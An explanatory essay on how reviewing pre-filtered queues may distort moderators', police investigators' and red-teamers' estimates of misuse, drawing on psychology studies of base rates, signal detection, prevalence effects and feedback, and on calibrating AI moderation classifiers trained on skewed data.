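| 0.7 | 20.6% | 21 points |
| 0.6 | 29.4% | 12 points |
| 0.5 | 33.1% | 8 points |

The guess was 13 times too high at the strictest threshold but only 1.25 times too high at the loosest. If participants were thinking of any rude comment, much of the apparent error would disappear.

The second study tested this with a signal detection task. This kind of task separately measures how well people can tell two kinds of item apart and their decision criterion, which is how much evidence they require before calling an item a violation (here, toxic). Participants looked at 20 Reddit comments, half of which the classifier had rated severely toxic, and picked out the ones they thought it had rated that way.

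Participants' average score for telling the comments apart, called d′, was 2.45, where 0 means guessing. With a neutral criterion, that corresponds to about 89% correct. Their average criterion was 0.02, almost exactly neutral, so as a group they did not have a looser idea of toxicity than the classifier, although individuals varied considerably. They still thought that 45% of Reddit accounts had posted something severely toxic, and all but eight of the 185 participants overestimated the share.

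In the third study, Lee and colleagues tried correcting the belief. They randomly assigned 611 people either to guess the Reddit figure and then learn the real one, along with similar findings, or to read about Reddit's history. People who received the correction felt more positive and saw less moral decline in the United States. They were also less likely to underestimate how much other Americans wanted less harmful content online. But they were no less cynical or more trusting of people in general than the control group.

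The correction text also told readers that most people never share toxic content, while the history of Reddit contained no comparable good news. Some of the improvement in mood might therefore have come from reading something reassuring, whether or not it corrected a mistake. The correction had no effect on cynicism or trust, so learning the true rate of misuse may not change reviewers' more general view of people either.

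### From ordinary users to reviewers

Part of the gap in these surveys may come from how people estimate percentages of any kind. When people are unsure of a percentage, they tend to hedge towards the middle, so they overestimate most small groups. Lee and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation. The odds that a Reddit account had posted a severely toxic comment were about 1 to 31, or 3%. Someone who settled halfway between those odds and even odds, on a multiplicative scale, would say about 1 to 5.6, or 15%.

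The halfway figure is only an assumption, but it shows that hedging could produce a large overestimate even if people had not seen a selected sample. To reach 41% by hedging alone, people would have to go about nine-tenths of the way to even odds. A better test would be to ask the same people about an equally rare but harmless activity, such as posting about beekeeping. Lee and colleagues say further research is needed on whether people misjudge harmless online behaviour as much.

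The participants were also ordinary members of the public who were not given a flagged queue to review. Their beliefs could have come from social media feeds, news coverage or general pessimism. In the first study, people who spent more time on Reddit were not clearly more or less accurate. This does not support the idea that exposure steadily makes people's estimates worse, but ordinary browsing is very different from judging hundreds of flagged posts a day.

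Reviewers have some advantages over these participants. They know that something flagged each post, they regularly see false alarms, and some can check an account's history. But they may also see much more harmful material and have little time to think about what their sample leaves out. The experiments can't show which of these differences matters more.

Reviewers also face a harder problem than Enke's participants, who knew what the hidden numbers could be and could work out the right correction. A moderator who remembers to allow for selection may still not know how large the correction should be. In the two-filter example, a moderator who divided the final queue's 59% by ten would get 5.9%, still 59 times the true rate.

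## Do moderators, investigators and red-teamers think worse of users?

No published study appears to have asked content reviewers to estimate what share of users misuse the service they review. Researchers have mostly studied how the work affects reviewers' health. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025), for example, covers 143 studies that tested psychological measures in related fields. But some interviewers have recorded what moderators say about other people, and psychologists have measured how suspicious police officers are.

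These findings are easy to overinterpret because distress, a low opinion of people and an overestimate of misuse don't always occur together. For example, a moderator can have nightmares and still know that violations are rare, think badly of people without having any figure in mind, or be cheerful and overestimate misuse a hundredfold.

### Distress

Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed 166 moderators after contacting contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. They defined the job as sorting through content flagged for possible removal. On questionnaires, 26% of the moderators scored high enough for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 48.5% for probable depression.

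They also compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who labelled data or did technical support. Five of the 19 moderators scored above the questionnaire's cutoff for PTSD, but trained interviewers diagnosed it in only one. The interviewers rated the moderators' symptoms as more severe on average than the other group's, though still mild. Three moderators had a current mood disorder, compared with none of the support workers.

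All of these findings are about distress. The closest these studies came to measuring beliefs was a 30-item questionnaire on negative thoughts such as "I feel like I am up against the world." High scores were the strongest and most consistent predictor of PTSD and depression symptoms. People who often think this way might also expect the worst of users, but the questionnaire covered only their own lives, so it can't show whether they do.

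Moderators who spent more hours a day on distressing content did not clearly have worse symptoms. Gauthier and colleagues point out that hours varied little, since most moderators spent about four or less a day on such content, perhaps because employers limit it. Comparing the estimates of heavily and lightly exposed reviewers at such companies would also be hard because their exposure would vary so little.

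### What moderators say about people

The clearest reports of a darker view come from Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2023), in *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators*. They interviewed 11 moderators from eight countries, all of whom had reviewed child sexual abuse material. Two of the themes they identified were cynicism about people and a sense that the world is a darker place. One moderator said, "I know now how dark the world can be." Moderators also spoke of having lived in a bubble before they took the job.

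A couple of the women had become suspicious of men in general and wondered whether they might be committing or watching such abuse. That comes close to a belief about how common offenders are, but the interviewers asked open questions about how the work affected people, and nobody gave a number. The researchers also had no comparison group and did not report how long each person had been in the job.

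Many of the moderators had become more protective of children, which doesn't require them to overestimate how common abuse is either. Someone who sees a terrible crash at a junction may avoid it afterwards without thinking crashes there are frequent. Spence and colleagues also quote a hate-speech moderator from an earlier study who kept scanning white men's tattoos for hate symbols and hated doing it. That moderator was more vigilant than their own beliefs justified.

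A gloomy outlook can also develop when most of the queue is harmless. Revealing Reality's *Cleaning Up in the Attention Economy* draws on interviews with five current or former moderators at a video platform. Software and a first round of human moderators had already removed much of the worst material. The five checked 1,300 to 1,700 videos a day, including popular and user-reported ones, and said most were fairly benign. They still spoke bleakly about people's appetite for violence and attention. One said "there are really disturbing people all over the place."

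If only 1% of 1,500 videos a day were disturbing, a reviewer would still see 15 a day, or more than 3,000 in a working year, which is enough to shape someone's view of humanity. But the five interviewees were a very small, self-selected group. The researchers approached well over 100 people, many of whom did not reply or said they could not talk about the work. The interviewers also asked why people post extreme content, which invites comments about the worst users.

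Roberts, Wood and Eadon give a less cynical picture in *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything*. They interviewed 19 trust and safety staff at a chat platform they call FanBase, where far-right extremists had planned a violent event a few years earlier. The staff felt a strong duty to prevent another one and preferred acting too often to acting too rarely. When they debated election misinformation in right-wing chat rooms, they asked whether their own left-wing views were affecting their judgement. Roberts and colleagues do not report that the staff had come to think badly of users in general.

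FanBase staff also had some of the numbers needed to estimate what share of users their queue represented. The team had about 40 people, and established moderators each handled 500 reports a week. At that rate, all 40 would have handled about 87,000 reports a month on a platform with 10 million monthly active users. Even if every report had been correct and about a different user, fewer than 1% of active users would have been reported offenders. This figure excludes offenders whom nobody reported. Roberts and colleagues did not ask whether anyone had made this calculation.

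### Believing false headlines

The best experiment on working moderators measured their beliefs about the world. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) tested whether moderators start to believe false claims they see repeatedly. First, 199 moderators at TaskUs, which supplies moderators to technology firms, rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19. After another task, they judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. Half of the headlines were true.

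The moderators rated 45.3% of the new headlines as true and 48.5% of the repeated ones. Repetition increased belief in true and false headlines about equally. The effect was similar in size among members of the public in India and the Philippines, so experience as a moderator did not seem to protect much against it. This is some reason to expect that moderators also share other biases found in volunteers, including the tendency to overlook how the examples they see were selected.

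The result does not show that moderators overestimate misuse. The effect could even lower their estimates, because a moderator who comes to believe a false claim will no longer recognize misinformation in posts that repeat it.

In a second experiment with 239 moderators, Lin and colleagues asked some to rate the headlines for accuracy instead of interest when they first saw them. This protected those moderators from the effect on false headlines. A warning alone may not be enough. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, which pools many such experiments, found no significant difference in the effect between people warned that some statements might be false and people given no warning.

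### Suspicion among police officers

Police officers also deal with a selected group of people, and researchers have measured their suspicion more directly. Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's guilty!*, used signal detection, the method that Lee and colleagues later applied to Reddit comments. Students and experienced investigators watched videos of suspects denying a mock crime. Half of the suspects had committed it. Training and experience made viewers more likely to say that a suspect was lying, but no better at telling lies from truth.

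The experimenters had told viewers that between a quarter and three quarters of the suspects were lying, so the investigators had a reason not to assume that nearly all of them were. They could still have expected the figure to be close to three quarters.

Untrained people, by contrast, tend to believe what others say. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* cites a large review in which untrained participants judged about 57% of statements to be true. This habit is sensible in everyday life, where most of what people say is probably true.

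*Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* summarises later research in which experienced officers were more confident than new ones and more inclined to doubt what others say. Researchers in Spain gave a questionnaire on general suspicion to 152 students, 89 police recruits and 88 experienced officers. The experienced officers scored higher than the other two groups, which did not differ from each other. This fits the idea that the job makes people suspicious, but the researchers compared different people at one time, so the result may instead reflect more suspicious officers staying in the police longer.

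Other experiments suggest that people's general suspicion doesn't always match how they judge individual cases. New officers, like experienced ones, tended to judge statements as lies, although they were no more suspicious in general than civilians. In another study, of students, trainees and officers, the best predictor of whether people leaned towards "lying" or "truthful" was which error worried them more, and those who feared missing a lie judged more people to be lying.

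FanBase's moderators had a similar worry, because missing an extremist group could lead to deaths. So a reviewer who removes many borderline posts may only be trying to avoid missing a dangerous one. The rate at which reviewers find violations is therefore poor evidence of how many users they think are abusive.

Specialisation might increase suspicion. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, a police study published in January 2026, officers from a criminal investigation office gave an innocent suspect higher guilt ratings than less specialised officers did. The finding was exploratory, so it needs to be replicated.

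The way police select people for interrogation also closely resembles a filtered queue. Officers often hold a preliminary interview to decide who is probably guilty, and some say they do not interrogate innocent people. Those officers treat the first interview as a nearly perfect filter, although Meissner and Kassin's results suggest that officers are not especially good at spotting lies.

Investigators of online child abuse resemble the moderators Spence and colleagues interviewed more closely than ordinary officers do. Most of the evidence Spence and colleagues cite about these investigators is again about distress. Some studies found more trauma symptoms and more time off work, while one survey found higher wellbeing than in the general adult population. Spence and colleagues warn that a cynical outlook may outlast the job, but they interviewed the moderators only once, so they could not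 test this.

### Red-teamers

Red-teamers write the hostile requests themselves, so they have a different reason to think badly of people. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) compare them to actors who struggle to leave disturbing roles behind. They argue for better support but present no new data on red-teamers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) reports little empirical research on the work's psychological effects, but lists changes to people's beliefs among the possible results of long exposure.

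For *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 content workers, including nine red-teamers, and interviewed 22, including seven who did red-teaming. They found guilt, intrusive thoughts and heightened vigilance, and one survey respondent reported feeling less empathy and compassion. Red-teamers could feel worse about themselves the better they were at getting a model to produce harmful output. The survey covered sleep, tools, workload and the effects of the job, but not how users behave.

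Four of the nine red-teamers in the survey also moderated content and labelled data. If they had been cynical about users, it would have been hard to tell which part of their work was the cause.

Writing attacks should not in itself change a red-teamer's estimate of how common misuse is. If a red-teamer writes 500 requests for help with a weapon and the model answers 50, the 10% success rate reflects the model's weaknesses against those requests. But the red-teamer would have written the same 500 requests whether one user in ten or one in ten million was seeking such help.

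Background research for an attack, however, can involve real people. One person Zhang and colleagues interviewed read white supremacist blogs to learn how the bloggers write. The blogs show that such people exist and how they express themselves, but the interviewee chose them for being extreme, so they can't show what share of an assistant's users hold similar views.

Pendse and colleagues suggest regularly showing red-teamers creative and positive material made with AI, to remind them that the harmful material they see is not representative. They mention a moderator who kept a more hopeful view of people by thinking of the good things most users post. This might well help morale, but a collection of inspiring examples is also a selected sample, so it would not show how common misuse is.

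### Other reasons for a darker view

Even if reviewers do think worse of users than other people do, the flagged queue might not be the cause.

Some reviewers may already have been more worried about abuse when they applied. A FanBase supervisor who is Jewish joined largely because Nazis had used the platform, and staff there could choose which kinds of content to review. Gauthier and colleagues found that 11 of the 19 American moderators had a history of major depression, compared with 7 of the 26 support workers. They did not assess anyone before the job began, so the moderators may already have been more prone to depression. If the most troubled reviewers leave first, a survey of current staff will also understate the effects of the work.

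Trauma could change a person's outlook even if they never mistake flagged content for typical content. Spence and colleagues class cynicism and the sense of a darker world as negative symptoms of PTSD. A single video might be enough to cause them, however representative the rest of the queue was. If trauma is the main cause, showing reviewers accurate statistics may do little to improve their view of people, much as the correction in Lee and colleagues' survey left cynicism and trust unchanged.

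Employers can also teach suspicion. Meissner and Kassin found the shift towards "lying" after training as well as after experience. At FanBase, the story of the violent event came up repeatedly, and the company had set up its anti-extremism team to prevent another. A new employee could pick up that sense of danger before opening any reports.

Finally, reviewers may have been too optimistic before and may now be closer to the truth. Suppose a new moderator thinks one user in a million shares a certain kind of abuse, when the real figure is one in 1,000. After a year, the moderator says one in 500. The moderator now thinks much worse of users, and the new estimate is twice the true rate, but the old estimate was 1,000 times too low.

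This is more plausible for kinds of abuse that most people never think about. Lee and colleagues found that Americans already greatly overestimate how many users post severely toxic comments, so new reviewers may have little optimism about those for the job to correct.

### An experiment that could settle the question

An employer could test whether seeing mostly flagged content makes reviewers think worse of users by giving new reviewers the same training and randomly assigning them to one of two queues. One queue would contain the usual flagged items. In the other, half of the items would be a random selection of everything posted. Because assignment would be random, differences between the groups could not be explained by the kind of people who choose this work.

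A mixed queue contains fewer disturbing posts as well as more ordinary ones, so the experiment should also vary the type of content. Half of each group could review violent content and the other half spam. If flagged queues inflate estimates of spam as much as estimates of violence, trauma is probably not needed to explain the effect.

Before training, and again after one and six months, reviewers would estimate:

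- the share of items in their own queue that are violations;
- the share of all posts on the service that are violations;
- the share of users active in the past month who posted at least one violation;
- the share of users who do something equally rare but harmless.

The questions would need to include the written policy so that everyone used the same definitions. Being asked the questions might itself make reviewers think about ordinary users, as Lin and colleagues' accuracy question changed how moderators treated headlines. To check for this, the employer could ask some reviewers only at the end.

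To score the reviewers' estimates, the company would need a probability sample of posts and another of accounts, judged by staff who did not know those estimates. If 0.1% of posts were violations, a random sample of 10,000 posts would contain about ten violations. Finding ten would put the true rate roughly between 0.05% and 0.18%, precise enough to show that a reviewer who says 5% is badly wrong.

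The study would not need very many participants. If estimates typically differ from the middle answer by a factor of five, about 85 people in each of the four groups, or 340 in all, would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a flagged queue that doubled estimates for one subject. Lin and colleagues recruited 438 moderators across their two experiments at TaskUs.

If selection neglect is at work, the flagged group's estimates for the whole service would be higher and less accurate than the mixed group's, even among reviewers who judged their own queue accurately. If estimates rose equally in both groups, the cause would more likely be something they shared, such as training or the workplace. If the flagged group's estimates started too low and moved closer to the true rate, the job would have made those reviewers better informed.

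The researchers should also follow up with people who quit, since three of Revealing Reality's five moderators had left within two years. A social platform would be the easiest place to start, because many of its posts are public.

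## Does a queue full of violations change how the next item is judged?

The items a reviewer has already seen may also affect how they judge the next one. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant how to unlock a phone that may or may not be theirs. One reviewer sees the request in the two-filter queue described earlier, where 59% of conversations are violations, and another sees it in a random sample of all conversations, where 0.1% are. Psychologists have studied how such a difference in how common violations are affects people's decisions, though mostly with images such as X-rays and coloured dots.

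### The best decision criterion

Signal detection theory, which researchers used in the Reddit and police experiments above, assumes that each item gives the reviewer some evidence of a violation. Violations give more of this evidence on average than harmless items, but the two groups overlap. d′ is the distance between the two averages divided by the spread within each group.

The decision criterion, c, is a point on the same scale, where zero is halfway between the two averages. A reviewer with a higher criterion needs more evidence to call an item a violation, so they make fewer false alarms (harmless items called violations) but more misses (violations called harmless).

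To keep the total cost of errors low, a reviewer should say "violation" when the odds of one are greater than the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. By Bayes' rule, those odds depend on the base rate as well as the evidence. If the evidence in each group follows a bell curve of the same width, the best criterion is:

best c = (1 ÷ d′) × ln[((1 − base rate) ÷ base rate) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)]

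Here ln is the natural logarithm. The table uses a d′ of 2.45, the average that Lee and colleagues measured for toxic comments.

| Base rate | Cost of a miss | Best c | Violations caught | Harmless items wrongly judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | Same as a false alarm | −0.15 | 92% | 14% |
| 0.1% | Same as a false alarm | 2.82 | 6% | 0.003% |
| 59% | 100 times a false alarm | −2.03 | 99.9% | 79% |
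| 0.1% | 100 times a false alarm | 0.94 | 61% | 1.5% |

In a random stream of a million conversations, a reviewer with a neutral criterion would wrongly judge about 110,000 harmless ones to be violations while catching 890 real ones. That many errors can justify a stricter criterion, even one that catches only 6% of violations.

If the wording of the phone request is equally common among violations and harmless conversations, the chance that it is a violation is 59% in the queue and 0.1% in the random sample. The two reviewers could therefore make different decisions and both be right. The formula applies only to uncertainty about facts, such as who owns the phone, and gives no reason to change what the policy forbids.

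The table probably understates how hard the queue is to judge. Two filters have already wrongly flagged the harmless conversations in it, so these are likely to resemble violations more than ordinary conversations do. That would lower d′ and lead to more errors.

### Misses when targets are rare

People usually raise their criterion when what they're looking for becomes rare. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated airport X-rays for guns and knives. When the share of bags containing a weapon fell from 50% to 2%, people missed a considerably larger proportion of the weapons, mainly because they required more evidence before reporting one. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

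*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, the criterion, or how much evidence people needed before reporting a target, was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not change reliably. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably either. The true average may be smaller, because less precise studies tended to report larger effects, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

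According to the formula, people are right to raise their criterion when targets are rare. But at an airport, missing a bomb is far worse than searching a harmless bag, so the best criterion is much lower than it would be if the two errors were equally bad. Most of the studies used low target rates of 2 to 5%, so it is less certain how people would behave at 0.1%.

### A wider category when its members are rare

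*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports what looks like the opposite effect. In the first study, 21 students judged 1,000 dots, one at a time, as blue or not blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students for whom the share stayed at 50% did not change their judgments in this way.

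The shift also occurred when the researchers told students that blue dots would become less common. In another version, they asked some students to answer consistently, but this alone did not reduce the shift. Offering some of those students a chance at a $10 bonus for consistency made the shift smaller but did not eliminate it.

Levari and colleagues then tried more complex judgements. When threatening faces became rare, students began to call more neutral faces threatening. In the study most like moderation, 84 students read short research proposals and approved or rejected them. As unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that would cause itching and present it as a remedy for itching.

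None of these questions has an objectively correct answer, so participants could change what they meant by "blue" or "unethical" without being wrong. A moderator with a written policy has less freedom, but can still interpret a phrase such as "graphic violence" more or less broadly.

The effect isn't universal. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite research that found it in judgements of women's body size but not men's. Ammalainen and Eppinger, in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, note that some people, particularly older adults, do not show it. Clearer Thinking, which repeats psychology studies, tested 201 women in 2024 and did not reproduce the original body-size result. It attributed the failure mainly to showing participants too few ambiguous bodies, so the failure is weak evidence against the effect.

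### Feedback can reverse the direction

Levari and Wolfe were both on the team that tried to explain the apparent conflict in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021). The team suspected that the effect of prevalence depended on whether people learned if their answers were right. They recruited 60 people online and analysed the answers of 51.

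Everyone judged two series of 600 dots from the blue–purple range. In one series, people learned after each dot whether they had answered correctly, and in the other they received no feedback. Half of the first 200 dots in each series came from the blue half of the range. That share then fell, without notice, to 10% for the remaining 400.

Once blue dots were rare, people given feedback called fewer dots blue across the whole colour range, while people given none called more dots blue. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed in either case, so the shift was mainly in their criterion for calling a dot blue.

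Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 48 people, using shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, and the rounded ones became rare. Feedback again raised people's criterion for calling a shape rounded. Without feedback, people who had not yet done the feedback series widened the rounded category, while those who had just finished it kept the high criterion they had learned.

The proposed explanation is that people track their errors when they get feedback, and otherwise track how often they say "yes". Suppose someone with a sensitivity (d′) of 2.45 and a neutral criterion judges 200 items. If half are targets, the person says "yes" 100 times, with 11 misses and 11 false alarms. If only 10% are targets and the criterion stays the same, the person says "yes" about 38 times, with 2 misses and 20 false alarms.

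A person who gets feedback notices that nearly all their errors are false alarms and becomes more reluctant to say "yes". If there is no feedback, the person notices only that their "yes" answers have dropped from 100 to 38. They could take this as a sign that they have become too reluctant, and so start saying "yes" to more doubtful items.

Lyu and colleagues think this happens mostly without conscious thought, and they did not measure what people were monitoring. Albrecht and Spektor discuss another explanation, range–frequency theory, in which people judge each item by its place among those they have recently seen. A purplish-blue dot would look bluer after a long run of purple ones. This would help explain why warnings and instructions don't prevent the change.

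A criterion shift probably doesn't fully explain the misses. When people received feedback, they sometimes missed even the clearest examples after targets became rare. They also answered slightly faster, so haste may have caused some of these misses.

### Further tests

Later experiments support the role of feedback, but when targets are rare, people raise their criterion with feedback more reliably than they lower it without feedback. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), participants searched for a letter T among Ls, with targets present in either 80% or 20% of displays. The 106 people who received feedback missed more targets when they were rare. The 98 who received none showed no reliable change in misses but made more false alarms when targets were rare.

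Other researchers found a weaker contrast. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and on cancerous white blood cells in which a low target rate raised the criterion when people received feedback. Without feedback, a low rate did not reliably move the criterion in either direction. Lyu and colleagues mention the same pattern in fingerprint examiners.

The type of feedback may matter too. In Caruso and colleagues' meta-analysis, feedback after every item made the rise in the criterion larger, but summaries after a block of items had no reliable effect. All six estimates for summaries came from one publication, so a moderator's weekly accuracy score might still have an effect.

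Checking identity documents is closer to some safety work. In *You shall not pass* (Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues, 2020), people compared pairs of faces to spot fake IDs. They were more likely to accept a mismatch when mismatches were rare.

Tests with news headlines are closer to moderating text. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* describes a large experiment and a replication in which people saw feeds of mostly true or mostly false headlines. They made more errors, and made them faster, on whichever type was less common, so someone in a mostly false feed was more likely to misjudge a true headline. This is the opposite of concept change and matches the direction in which the formula would move the criterion.

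A stream of bad examples can also affect what people think of the source. Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024), in *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust and Fuels Overconfidence*, randomly assigned 2,735 Americans to see sets of headlines that were between 17% and 83% false. People who saw a higher share of false headlines trusted the news less. This is experimental evidence that a selected sample can lower someone's opinion of a whole category, although trusting the news less is not the same as estimating that more of it is false.

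### A prediction for moderators

Moderators usually judge the next post before learning whether their last decision was right, since any correction comes later, from an appeal or a quality check. If they respond like participants who received no feedback, their criterion will shift in the wrong direction when the queue changes.

Suppose a moderator who judges 500 items a day moves from the first-filter queue, where 7.4% are violations, to the final queue, where 59% are. With a d′ of 2.45 and a neutral criterion, the number of items the moderator calls violations would rise from 84 a day to 285. The moderator might feel they were becoming too harsh, and so start to let more doubtful items through.

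When Levari and colleagues raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, people became less likely to call an ambiguous dot blue. A moderator whose queue is full of violations might therefore think worse of users but judge a borderline post more leniently, because it looks mild beside the others.

The reverse could happen when a queue becomes milder, for example because the company has hired more moderators and they now reach lower-scoring posts. Moderators might then remove borderline posts that they once left up. A manager who looked only at the number of removals could miss a real fall in violations.

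These are predictions from experiments with dots, shapes and short proposals, and they apply only when the mix of items in the queue changes. A reviewer whose queue has always had the same mix may not shift their judgments. Written policies with examples might reduce the shift, although Lyu and colleagues found that showing examples of the categories did not change the effect in their simpler tasks.

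The effects of an earlier queue may also last after a moderator leaves it. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, reports that the effects of prevalence and feedback persisted from one set of images to the next. A moderator who changes queues might need time to adjust, even after learning the new queue's base rate.

Moderators get some feedback, but it is selective. Users appeal when a moderator removes their posts, so successful appeals reveal false alarms. Appeals don't reveal misses, because users have no reason to appeal when their own violating posts stay up. A moderator who hears mainly about successful appeals might raise the criterion, while one whose managers discuss every missed threat might lower it. In a mammography experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to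 report cancer.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested partial feedback on a platform where people compete to label medical images. Their 290 participants looked for blast cells, a sign of cancer, among images of white blood cells, and received feedback on a third of the images. Blast cells made up either 20% or 50% of the images with feedback, and always 20% of the rest.

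With the 20% feedback set, individuals missed about 35 to 40% of the blast cells and mistook 10 to 15% of the healthy cells for blast cells. With the 50% set, they missed fewer blast cells but raised more false alarms. A company that chooses which decisions to check could change its moderators' criterion in the same way, perhaps without intending to.

Feedback may not have been the only cause. The 50% set also raised the share of blast cells among all the images to 30%, and prizes depended only on the images with feedback. Participants who wanted to win therefore had good reason to judge every image as if half the images showed blast cells.

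### When reviewers know that something flagged the item

Unlike most participants in these experiments, moderators know that their queue contains an unusually high share of violations. That knowledge could have some of the same effect as feedback. In earlier experiments that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students learned before each block what share of the cell images showed blast cells, then received no feedback during the block.

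The students did not broaden what they counted as a blast cell when blast cells were rare. They missed 51% of the blast cells when these made up 10% of the cells shown, and they called more than half of the healthy cells blast cells when the rate was 90%. They had first practised with feedback, which could also have encouraged this pattern.

Epping and colleagues treat these shifts as a bias, but the students may have been using the base rate sensibly. With a d′ of 2 and equal costs, following the formula would mean missing 54% of targets at the low rate and raising false alarms on 54% of non-targets at the high one. In moderation, the same policy would still remove the posts of most innocent people in a queue full of violations.

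Asking more reviewers may not help if they all know the same base rate. When Epping and colleagues combined up to seven students' answers by majority vote, the errors at these two extremes became more common. If each of three independent reviewers has a 55% chance of wrongly removing a harmless post, the majority will remove it 57% of the time.

The students knew the rate, but no software had flagged individual images as suspicious. A visible flag might have a further effect. Caruso and colleagues list computer-aided detection and cues from AI among the factors that can influence the low-prevalence effect.

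A reviewer might count the same flag twice. The odds of a violation in the final queue are 720 to 500, or 59%, which already accounts for both filters' flags. If the reviewer starts from that correct figure and then treats the second filter's flag as another reason for suspicion, they multiply the odds by 18 a second time and raise their estimate to 96%.

Reviewers can make the same mistake when they read the conversation. Suppose the first filter only looks for certain phrases, which appear in 80% of violations and 1% of harmless conversations. Every conversation it flags contains one of them, so the reviewer learns nothing new by finding one, and the estimate should stay at 7.4%. A reviewer who adjusted again because these phrases are 80 times as common in violations would reach 86.5%.

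Real classifiers use many features at once, so reviewers have a harder time knowing what a score already includes. They should still give full weight to information the software did not have. If the filter reads only text and the person asking about the locked phone has attached a receipt for it, the receipt is new evidence, no matter how many flags the conversation has.

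## Do automated reviewers show the same distortion?

An AI model that judges flagged posts usually has no memory of earlier cases, though its developers can give it one. Without one, it can't become more cynical over a year, as some moderators say they have. Its judgments can still lean towards finding violations because of the examples it learned from, the other items in its prompt, or the record of past flags that developers use to retrain it.

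### What a "picture of users" can mean for a model

A researcher can check whether a person overestimates misuse by asking what share of users they believe break the rules. Asking a model the same question is less informative, because its answer may reflect what people have written on the subject and have little to do with how it judges posts.

A better measure is the base rate that a model's scores imply. Suppose a model gives 1,000 randomly chosen posts an average 20% chance of being violations, and people who check those posts find ten violations. The scores imply 200 violations, 20 times as many as people found.

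An automated reviewer's scores reveal more about its implied base rate than its decisions do, because the decisions also depend on how much the developer fears missing a threat. That base rate describes posts, not users, since a model that judges one post at a time can't distinguish ten violations by one user from ten violations by ten users.

### A base rate learned in training

Developers often train classifiers on far more violations than real traffic contains, since a random sample would include very few to learn from. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built an early moderation classifier. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. The team therefore looked for extra prompts to which the current classifier gave high or uncertain scores, and found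 as many as 22 times more examples of rare violations.

A classifier trained this way picks up the base rate of its training set along with the signs of a violation. If half of the examples were violations, a score of 0.9 means that 90% of similar items would be violations in a half-and-half mix. Bayes' rule gives the correction for a different mix:

odds in use = odds from the score × (odds of a violation in use ÷ odds of a violation in training)

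A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, and the training odds were 1 to 1. If 0.1% of real posts are violations, the odds in use are 1 to 999. The corrected odds are therefore 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. The same score can mean very different things on different services:

| Score after training on half violations | Real chance if 1% of posts are violations | Real chance if 0.1% are |
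|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% |

The correction matters when a developer sets the cut-off at 0.9 and expects nine in ten flags to be right, or when a moderator sees "90%" beside a post. It makes no difference to a filter that sends the highest-scoring 1% of posts to a moderator, because the posts rank in the same order with or without it.

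It also assumes that only the mix of violations and harmless posts has changed, and that each kind looks the same in training as in use. That assumption can fail badly when the training or test items come from a flagged queue. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on hand-labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. The researchers judged 2.7% of 1,000 random posts to be harmful under Bluesky's policy, compared with 83.7% of 1,000 posts that Bluesky's own moderation service had already labelled.

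On the already labelled posts, 88% of Gemini 3.5's flags were correct, compared with 55% on the random posts. For GPT-5.6, precision fell from 87% to 31%. Bayes' rule predicts some fall when a smaller share of posts is harmful, but that change alone would have caused a much larger one. The published figures imply that Gemini 3.5 wrongly flagged about two thirds of the harmless posts in the labelled set but only about 1.5% of the harmless random posts. If its error rates on the labelled set had applied to the random posts, its precision there would have been about 4%.

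The harmless posts in a flagged queue are mostly difficult ones, so testing a model on the queue can greatly overstate its false alarm rate on ordinary traffic. The violations also differed between the two sets. Gemini 3.5 caught 97% of violations in the labelled set and 67% in the random set, which contained only 27 violations.

Unbalanced training data can also teach a classifier to treat harmless phrases as signs of harm. Early versions of OpenAI's classifier rated the bare phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. An odds correction can't fix this, because it would still leave the phrase ranked above other harmless text.

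Markov and colleagues instead changed the data, adding 69,000 artificial examples in which negative descriptions applied either to groups of people or to things such as a black blanket, so that mentioning a group was no longer enough to signal hate. A combined measure of precision and recall for hateful content, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

Factory inspection has a similar problem. *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift* (2026) notes that developers may train inspection models only on images of faulty products, although most products are sound. A model trained this way can miss fewer faults but raise more false alarms.

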